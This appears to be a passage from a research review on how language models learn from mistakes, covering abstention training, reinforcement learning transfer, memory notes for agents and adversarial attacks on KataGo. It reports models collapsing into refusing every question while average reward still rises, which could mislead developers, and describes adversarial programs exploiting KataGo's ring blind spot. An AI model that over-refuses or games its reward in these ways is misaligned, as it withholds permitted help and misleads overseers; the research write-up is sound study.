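Llama3.1-8B was trained on a question set called CRAG and tested on three others. When it had no documents to consult, its average error rate on those three fell from 55.9% to 21.9%, while its share of right answers fell only from 29.5% to 28.4%. Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers. Across all four sets, its share of right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

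They also tested the model on grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it solved only 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%, saying "I don't know" even to problems it could solve before. After reinforcement learning, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

Developers can adjust the balance between avoiding errors and giving right answers by changing the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5 in a version that could consult documents, errors on CRAG fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) recommends moderate rewards for abstaining, particularly for larger models.

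A model trained with a fixed reward is equally cautious with every user. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence in the question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow such targets, with penalties based on the same formula.

An earlier attempt had failed because the model did not respond to the target. He and colleagues traced this to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the group abstains and half is wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are 0 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are still +1 and −1, and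 the larger penalty has no effect on them.

They removed the division. Very large penalties could then make training unstable, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. After these changes, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate of a model with 4 billion weights from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

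The model therefore responded to a 90% target but did not meet it. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that, out of 100 questions, right answers fell from about 55 to 41 and wrong ones from about 26 to 10, so the model lost nearly one right answer for each error it avoided.

### When a model stops answering

Penalising errors can also teach a model to refuse every question. Suppose a model gets 30% of its training questions right, and scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0 for a refusal. It then scores −40 per hundred questions if it answers them all, and 0 if it refuses them all. It would score highest by answering only the questions it will probably get right, but the model may not learn to do this.

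In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion weights stopped answering questions it could still solve. They explain that penalties for wrong answers make the model less likely to answer questions in general, including those it would get right. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the rewards that would teach it to answer again. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model also weakens. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer who watches only that number would think training was going well.

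*KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. These rewards don't always cause a collapse, though. Wei and colleagues used them to train a Qwen model that would also have lost points on CRAG by answering everything, and it still answered 24.9% of the questions correctly after training, compared with 30.6% before.

Che and colleagues propose that the model should always give an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The confidence earns a score of 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model maximizes its expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, and software can then withhold answers whose confidence falls below the user's threshold. Because the model keeps answering during training, it keeps getting feedback on which questions it can answer correctly.

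Other researchers still let the model abstain but vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model is likely to get right, and reduces it further when the model refuses too often. *CalibraRL* (2026) bases the reward on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right.

### Results for the three kinds of factual error

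Abstention training helps most with missing facts. It turns many guesses into "I don't know", including on questions from other sources, but the user still has to find the date of Mill Bridge elsewhere. Training on the date itself teaches it to the model, and self-distillation limits the damage to the model's other knowledge, but the model will need another correction for the next bridge whose date it doesn't know.

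When a model knows a fact but fails to use it, abstaining is a poor remedy because the model could have answered correctly, and it is often confident in its wrong answer. Training can improve recall instead. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on facts it recalled only some of the time, the model got 69.9% of similar test facts right, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on facts it already knew well.

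Reinforcement learning may help here too. Wei and colleagues tested questions that ask which of two candidates is, for example, larger, much like the choices between two scientists in TrapQA. Errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop in errors came from more right answers. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 100 such questions, and some of the errors may have come from facts the model didn't know.

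Errors that contradict a supplied text are harder to separate from other errors. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B retrieved documents, training reduced its average error rate across the four question sets from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, training had slightly reduced right answers, so the model probably learned to make better use of the documents. But retrieved documents can be wrong or leave out the answer, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily contradict them, and the researchers didn't count how many did.

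## Does learning from one reasoning error carry over to other problems?

"I don't know" is a poor answer to a problem that contains everything needed to solve it. A model that subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis needs to learn to ignore irrelevant numbers, which would help with many other problems. Learning from a reasoning error can therefore carry over more widely than learning from a mistake about an unknown birthday.

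To train a model on the kiwi mistake, a developer could show it the wrong solution with a correction, or have it attempt the problem many times and reward the attempts that end in 190, the right answer. She could also have it practise on variants she writes, with bruised apples or old coins instead of small kiwis.

### Showing the mistake and its correction

An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, collected wrong solutions from several models and asked GPT-4 to find the faulty step, explain it and finish the solution correctly. In one of the examples they gave GPT-4, James spends $2,000 making a film and sells 50,000 copies at a profit of $9 each. The wrong solution gives his profit as $450,000, and the correction subtracts the $2,000 cost. The researchers discarded corrections that ended in a wrong answer. They rated 46 of a sample of 50 corrections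 as good or excellent.

They then fine-tuned five models on ordinary worked solutions, with and without the corrections. The corrections raised every model's score on all five tests, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. It also gained 1.3 and 1.5 points on two mathematics tests that were not a source of training problems, so the benefit carried over. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024) also reports consistent gains from fine-tuning on right and wrong solutions together.

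The gains were small for the effort. Training on more than 12,000 corrections removed about a ninth of LLaMA-2-70B's errors on GSM8K, and some of that improvement came from having more training text. When the versions with and without corrections trained on the same amount of text, the advantage shrank from 2.1 points to 1.4.

Corrections alone raised LLaMA-2-70B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 23.6% to 25.0%. Adding variants that GPT-4 wrote of problems models had got wrong raised it to 29.3%. Basing the new problems on failed ones worked better than basing them on randomly chosen ones.

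### Learning to go back

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch to correct themselves in the middle of a solution. The models solved artificial school math problems by calculating one quantity after another. Their most common mistake was starting on a quantity too early. For example, a model might begin to calculate a school's total number of backpacks before it had worked out how many were in each room.

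A program inserted false starts like this into the training solutions, each followed immediately by a marker for going back. Training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems in this set needed 23. A model trained on error-free solutions solved 78% of the hardest problems, while a model trained on solutions with a 50% chance of a false start at each step solved about 94%. The second model had also seen fewer problems, because both models trained on the same amount of text and the false starts took up space.

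The inserted mistakes did not teach the models to make mistakes. A model trained with a 20% chance of a false start at each step went back fewer than 0.3 times per test problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely continuation, so the model usually wrote one.

Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Even in a model trained only on error-free solutions, internal activity often changed after a false start, and a little extra training produced a detector that was 99% accurate. But when the researchers used the detector to send the model back for another random try, the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

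Teaching the model to correct mistakes after its original training was also hard. According to the conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, LoRA fine-tuning on solutions with false starts brought the model trained on error-free data to 83% accuracy at best, and some settings lowered it to 65%. Fine-tuning all the weights worked but took about as much text as the original training. A simpler way to make the training data, copying a random later sentence into an earlier place as a fake mistake, also worked fairly well, giving 91%.

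These experiments covered one family of artificial problems and one kind of mistake. Today's reasoning models already go back and forth as they work, so developers have found ways to bring out or teach something similar. The results still suggest that a small update may not be enough to teach a model a skill it lacks.

### One problem and a million attempts

Some of the most striking evidence for transfer comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The model has to find the wind speed that gives a certain pressure on a sail, given that pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. The listed answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

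After training on a single problem, the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on the single problem raised scores in every branch of mathematics in MATH500, and by 2 to 4 points on two sets of school science questions.

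Although the model trained on only the sail problem, each training step used 1,024 attempts at it. The model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps (about 1.4 million attempts). By step 1,860, its solutions to the sail problem mixed the right calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its solutions to test problems were still readable and accurate.

The model could also nearly solve the sail problem before training. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. Training on the problem therefore can't have taught it much new mathematics, so Wang and colleagues tried other treatments to find out what had changed.

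| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem and a solution in its prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| 20 steps of training towards more varied text, with no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for any final answer in the required format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for finding the cube root of 2,048 | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Reward for solving the sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

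Much of the gain came from finishing answers properly. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 solutions had a final answer in the required format, and about 40% ended in repetition. Rewarding the format, whether or not the answer was right, produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the gain in the average. When a second model graded the untrained model's answers without regard to format, the score was nearly the same, so few of the failures were right answers in the wrong format.

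In the sail problem, the model most often went wrong at the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. Training it on that step alone worked little better than rewarding the format. Training on the whole problem helped more, perhaps because it gave the model more varied reasoning to practise. A system that trained only on the step it had failed could therefore miss much of the benefit.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked even better.

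### What the reward changes

Some models improve even when trained with incorrect rewards. When Wang and colleagues replaced 90% of the answers to their 1,209 problems with wrong ones, the Qwen model still reached 67.8% on MATH500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B but not LLaMA-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. According to the paper, test problems had leaked into Qwen's earlier training data, and the new training led the model to recall answers it had memorised.

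*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards produce gains because the training mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Under either explanation, results for Qwen may not hold for other models. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where reinforcement learning changes a model's solutions. The training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 hard competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write new solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

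The untrained model could therefore write 96% of a much better solution. But the solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% is roughly 250 replaced tokens, and the right replacements were hard to find without the trained model. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit, and a method that favours solutions to which the untrained model already assigns high probability didn't either.

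Another way to check whether a model had an ability before training is to let the untrained model attempt a problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 2%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 256 attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which untrained models caught up with trained ones when both had many attempts. On those problems, training had mainly made rare successes common, which is still very useful because a user normally sees one answer.

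### Transfer between subjects

Studies of RLVR on different subjects disagree about how far the gains spread. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%, while training on games barely improved performance on games but improved algebra by 21.8%. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to teach models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims raised their accuracy on GSM8K from 83% to 88%, while training them to imitate worked examples left it at about 82%.

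*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that transfer between subjects is more uneven. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly after training on those same tasks. The paper notes that these last three are less common in pretraining data. A likely reason is that training on one subject can bring out skills in another only if the model already learned them in pretraining.

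Transfer also depends on which subject a model trains on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that mathematics training helped every other subject it tested, while writing SQL database queries was the most isolated skill. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the training subject has a strong effect. It proposes choosing subjects partly by whether their gradients point in similar directions, since an update for one then also lowers the loss on the others.

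### Go programs that kept losing to variants

The clearest evidence against transfer comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program was weak at ordinary Go but won by exploiting KataGo's blind spots. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late.

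Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo could learn from these defeats. They examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions that occur in known attacks.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo.
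- They built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's own type was the cause.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often the attackers won. A program plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions.

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
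|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on attack positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on those two attacks as well | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
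| The same | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack adapted to it | 65,536 | 78% |

After practising on attack positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round series it could usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. It lost to new attacks because they varied the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it in ways its training had not covered, not because it had forgotten what it learned. People see these attacks as versions of the same trick, and an amateur can learn to defend against it.

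The new attackers also needed little computation. The separately trained ring attack took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% win rate shows, but none removed the weakness.

This test is harsher than ordinary use, because chatbot users don't train a program to search for failures. Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo for years without anyone reporting the trick. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs failed to learn the general idea of a ring, even after training on many examples. They suggest that practice on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

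### Counting letters in other words

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" is a similar case in language models. Developers seem to have fixed it only in its original form. The failures collected in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* also include counting the r's in a made-up word, where a model can't rely on a memorized answer.

In wider tests, models miscounted letters in many words besides "strawberry". They averaged only 50.3% on the letter tasks in *CharBench*. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds that several small open models counted letters little better than the 33% expected by chance. The Gemma and Qwen models usually gave the same number, often 1, whatever the word. If a model like this learned to answer "3" for "strawberry", it would still have no method for counting letters in other words.

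But a model may already have the skills needed for a general fix. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that Gemma2-9B correctly spelled out 97.4% of 814 common single-token words but had trouble determining whether a word contained a given letter. Training it to write out the spelling before answering would use an ability it already had, and the method would apply to any word it could spell. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the spelling when it correctly counted one D in DEEPSEEK.

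Whether correcting a model's count of the r's in "strawberry" carries over to other problems depends on what the developer rewards. A model can answer "3" by memorising that one word. If the developer trains it on many words, with different counts and some invented spellings, memorising stops working, and a model that spells out each word before counting will earn more reward.

### Training on the puzzle in front of it

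Another approach, called test-time training, is to train a model on each new problem just before it answers. Researchers have tried this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few example grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, fine-tuned a pretrained language model on ARC before and during the test. They also had the model solve several transformed versions of each puzzle, reversed the transformations on its answers, and took a vote among them. This voting method raised accuracy by up to 260% in relative terms, and fine-tuning during the test raised it by up to a further 300%. The full system scored 58% on ARC's private test set, the best result at the time.

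According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), similar methods raised scores on the first ARC set from 20–30% to over 40% in the 2024 competition. On the harder second set, released in 2025, the 2024 methods scored in the low single digits. The systems could still update their weights for each puzzle, so that ability was not enough. The pretrained models may have lacked the concepts that the new puzzles needed, or a few examples may not have been enough to learn them.

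The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes progress on the first set to extra computation during the test, including training on individual puzzles. Other systems improved by reasoning for longer. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 97.5% on the first set.

Test-time training also differs from learning from an error because each puzzle comes with correct examples, so nobody has to notice a mistake. The training is aimed at that puzzle, so a high score doesn't show that the system improves from one puzzle to the next.

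### Bringing out an ability or supplying one

Transfer was widest when training brought out an ability the model already had, such as finishing a solution or using mathematics from pretraining. It was narrowest in Go, where the program had no general concept of the ring. Physics of Language Models shows that training on false starts can also supply a missing skill, but doing so took a great deal of text.

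This is partly because GRPO, the RLVR algorithm that Wang and colleagues mainly used, gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. Before training, the model gave the listed answer to the sail problem 6.3% of the time, so about 41% of their eight-attempt groups would contain both right and wrong attempts. If the chance of a right answer were 1 in 10,000, only about 0.08% of groups would, and with 128 groups in each training step, a right answer would turn up about once every ten steps.

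The results for other single problems fit this. For two of the 14 problems tried, the model almost never gave the listed answer, once because the problem was too hard and once because the listed answer was wrong. Training on each of these alone raised the MATH500 score by 9 and 18 points respectively, and probably only improved the format of the model's answers. Training on any one of the other 12 raised the score by at least 28 points.

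Further training improves an ability less when earlier training has already brought it out. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a version of the same model that its developer had already trained further, averaged 35.6% on the six tests before Wang and colleagues trained it. That was slightly more than the original model reached after training on the sail problem. Training on the same problem raised the Instruct version's average only to 37.1%.

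One exception was a small model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which still gained 6.9 points on average from the sail problem. But companies train their released chatbots with far more reinforcement learning than either of these models had, so a chatbot is unlikely to gain hugely from one problem. More of its remaining reasoning errors probably require a new skill to fix, and a single correction gives the model very little to learn that skill from.

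## Could written notes replace changes to the model's weights?

One correction may not be enough to train a new skill into a model, but it can be enough to write a rule. Software can save the rule outside the model and add it to the prompt whenever it seems relevant. Because the weights don't change, a new rule can't cause catastrophic forgetting, and a user can remove the rule by deleting a line of text.

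### From a wrong total to a rule

Most research on this subject uses agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running code or searching files. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a shop's total sales in March. In this invented case, the agent learns from its error in seven steps:

1. **Attempt.** The agent writes a program that adds up the prices of everything sold, and reports $1,228,000.
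2. **Feedback.** The user replies that the shop never sells that much in a month.
3. **Review.** The agent rereads its work, looks at the data and finds that the database records electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars.
4. **Rule.** It writes: "Electronics prices in this database are in cents. Divide them by 100 before combining them with other prices."
5. **Storage.** The software saves the rule in a file.
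6. **Retrieval.** Two weeks later, another user asks for the average price of an order. The software searches the file and adds the rule to the prompt.
7. **Application.** The agent divides the electronics prices by 100 in its new program.

The third step is the hardest, because the user said only that the total was wrong. If the agent had just noted the correct total for March, $40,000, the note would have been useless for the question about orders.

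### Reflexion and its successors

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an early version of this loop. After each attempt, the model uses the result, sometimes just a pass or fail, to write a short note about what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by 22 percentage points. It also improved results by 20% on a set of reasoning questions and by up to 11% on Python problems. These gains came from retrying the same tasks, and applying a lesson to a different task is harder.

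Later systems keep a single document that grows over many tasks. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), the model updates a cheat sheet as it works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, calls the document a playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes ACE as a cycle of generating an attempt, reflecting on it and curating the playbook.

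*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared both systems with a much simpler one that keeps records of earlier attempts and puts them in the prompt without drawing general lessons from them. The table shows success rates on AlfWorld.

| Model | No memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | Records of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 58% | 79% | 90% |
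| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 50% | 60% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 81% | 73% | 92% |

The plain records scored highest every time. On AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through the interfaces of simulated apps, the differences were smaller. ACE did best with Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring 74% compared with 68% without memory, but at least one version of the plain records scored higher than ACE with each of the other three models. Dynamic Cheatsheet did better than no memory with only one of the four models. The tested models were all fairly small, and stronger ones may write better rules.

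### Do agents with memory improve from task to task?

Many memory tests consist only of questions about earlier conversations. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models with near-perfect scores on one such test scored only 40% to 60% on *MemoryArena* (2026), where agents need what they learned in earlier tasks to complete later ones. This may be partly because agents don't always use the facts they have. In a pilot study for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents with the correct fact in their context failed to act on it about half the time. Similarly, in the TrapQA errors, models had a decisive fact about a scientist but still chose the wrong scientist.

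A high score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each agent twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once with a fresh start on every task. They defined the gain as

gain = (*r*_with − *r*_without) / (*r*_max − *r*_without),

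where the first two *r*'s are the average scores with and without experience, and *r*_max is the highest possible average. An agent that rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which records electronics prices in cents. The agent scores higher when it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

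| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts notes and retrieves the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
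| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the largest gain of any system, and GPT-5.4 gained less than half as much from a notepad as from its full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but that is too strong as a general rule. Mem0 did as well as the full history at the same cost, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad, though within the margin of error. The series also usually had only tens of tasks, whereas an agent that works for months will fill its context window and have to leave something out.

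The gains varied greatly by field. Agents clearly learned to forecast sales and to map which radio channels were in use, but they learned almost nothing from a series of epidemiological studies, where chance correlations seem to have misled them. In the database task, they often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests stronger models on longer work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. The agents' weights stay fixed, but their notes carry over. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42% of all assignments with one try each, and 48% when it could revise once after feedback. With revision, it passed 86% of the first assignments and, of the later ones it reached, 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth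 and 70% of the fifth.

These figures don't improve steadily, but they can't show how much the notes helped, because later assignments have longer checklists, which makes them harder, and an agent reaches them only on tasks that suit it. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring how much memory contributes would take a second run in which the tester resets the notes before every task.

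*EvoMemBench* (2026) compares 15 memory methods and finds that none works best in every setting. Memory helped most when tasks were difficult or the current context lacked needed information.

### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its notes

Notes that a model updates after every task can get worse as the model gains experience. Zhang and colleagues took 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from them, with access to the correct solutions. When it wrote all its lessons at once, it still solved every puzzle afterwards. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% after ten rounds.

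When researchers select problems that a model has just solved, its accuracy will probably fall on a retest, because a few of those successes were lucky. But luck would have affected both versions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test of 33 puzzles ten times, and average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

Stronger models also have this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own notes for 400 steps, and all four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% with it, and ended at 48%. GLM 5.2 fell back to where it had started, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended about 10 points below their scores without memory.

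To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
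| Writes no notes and keeps records of its attempts | 76.6% |

The influence of old notes on new ones may matter more than rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging single step. In their results, preventing rewriting added 7 points, and hiding the old notes added another 20. A model that reads a slightly wrong early note while writing the next one may repeat the error.

Rewriting also tends to remove the conditions under which a rule holds. In the shop example, the model might shorten its note to "Divide prices by 100", which would make the price of every book and chair a hundred times too low. In AlfWorld, some tasks involve only moving an object and others involve cleaning it first, and overgeneralised lessons from one kind of task interfered with the other.

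Losing the reason for a rule also makes it harder to tell when the rule no longer applies. If the shop later converts its whole database to dollars, an agent whose note mentions the cents can check whether that is still true, but an agent whose note contains only the instruction to divide has nothing to check. Patel had a similar experience with Claude Code, which undid his improvements after a summary left out the reasons for them.

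### Notes that are false from the start

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed at a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. Another model compared each failure with a successful run to find where they diverged, and traced 52% of the failures to a note. The note was wrong in 20% of all cases, and in the other 32% it was right but the agent used it in the wrong situation, misapplied it or overlooked a better one.

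Wrong notes are common because an agent usually learns only whether a whole attempt succeeded and has to guess which of its many actions made the difference. In AlfWorld, for example, an agent wrote that a lamp task ends as soon as the object is beside the lit lamp, although the attempt it based the note on contradicted this.

The other 48% of failures had no visible link to memory, and many probably happened by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved.

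Their remedy, WikiTrace, links every note to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record. The agent starts with all the notes and opens the record when a note lacks detail, conflicts with another note or comes from a failed attempt. On average over eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 without memory and between 80.3 and 81.7 with three older memory systems. It scored 87.0 with WikiTrace's notes alone and 90.2 with the links as well. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the notes alone and 4.5% with the links as well.

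WikiTrace's notes may have done well even without the links because the system writes separate notes for each attempt and never merges or edits them, which avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues found. But WikiTrace wrote all its notes before the test began. A store that grows for a year will collect outdated and contradictory notes, and an agent would have to consult the records more and more often.

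### Too many notes

Suppose each of the million kinds of mistakes in the earlier example needs a note of 30 tokens. The notes would total 30 million tokens, 30 times what a context window of one million tokens can hold, so the software would have to choose a few for each task.

It can choose well when a request shares words with the right note, as a question about Mill Bridge would. Lessons about reasoning are harder to retrieve. A model that has subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis might write "Ignore numbers that don't affect the answer", but a new problem about old coins contains nothing that obviously matches this note. To see that the note applies, the agent would have to notice that one of the numbers is irrelevant, and if it could do that, it wouldn't need the note. The prompt can permanently hold a few rules of this kind, but not thousands.

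*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) concluded that the similarity of the notes in a store doesn't predict when the store will fail. Researchers have proposed that memory eventually makes agents worse because the notes in a growing store become so alike that the software can't tell them apart. The paper tested this idea on 805 saved stores from 13 memory methods and in new runs of up to 5,000 tasks.

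The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) attributes the decline to the total amount an agent has written rather than to any single bad note. But in an online shopping simulation, Zhang and colleagues raised an agent's success rate by deleting a single note that had led it to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product.

### The case that notes are enough

Supporters of notes think that these are faults of current models and that written memory could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. They imagine an agent that finishes each task by writing a few short notes that stay in every later prompt and detailed documentation that it can search when necessary.

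For a rough estimate of how long an agent could keep adding notes, suppose its context window holds a million tokens and it needs half of them for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. If it moves most of the detail into the documentation and adds only 1,000 tokens a day, filling that half will take 500 days. By then its developer will have released a new model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

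Notes are easier to carry over to a new model than changes to the weights. A company that had trained its own version of a model on its daily work would need to repeat the training for each new release, while a text file works with any model. The notes may lose some value in the move, however. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* measures a loss when notes pass from a strong model to a weaker one, though its own method reduces this loss by 4 to 7%. An upgrade would normally move notes in the other direction, from a weaker model to a stronger one.

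Supporters also expect models to get much better at writing notes, because developers can train them to do it. A developer could have a model complete a task and write notes, give the notes to a fresh copy, and reward the model according to how well the copy does on similar tasks. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the copy when to ignore the notes. Writing for a fresh copy is difficult because the model has to work out which of its knowledge came from its weights and which came from the session. But developers can measure how well the notes work, so they could use reinforcement learning to train this skill.

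### The case that a frozen model can't keep learning

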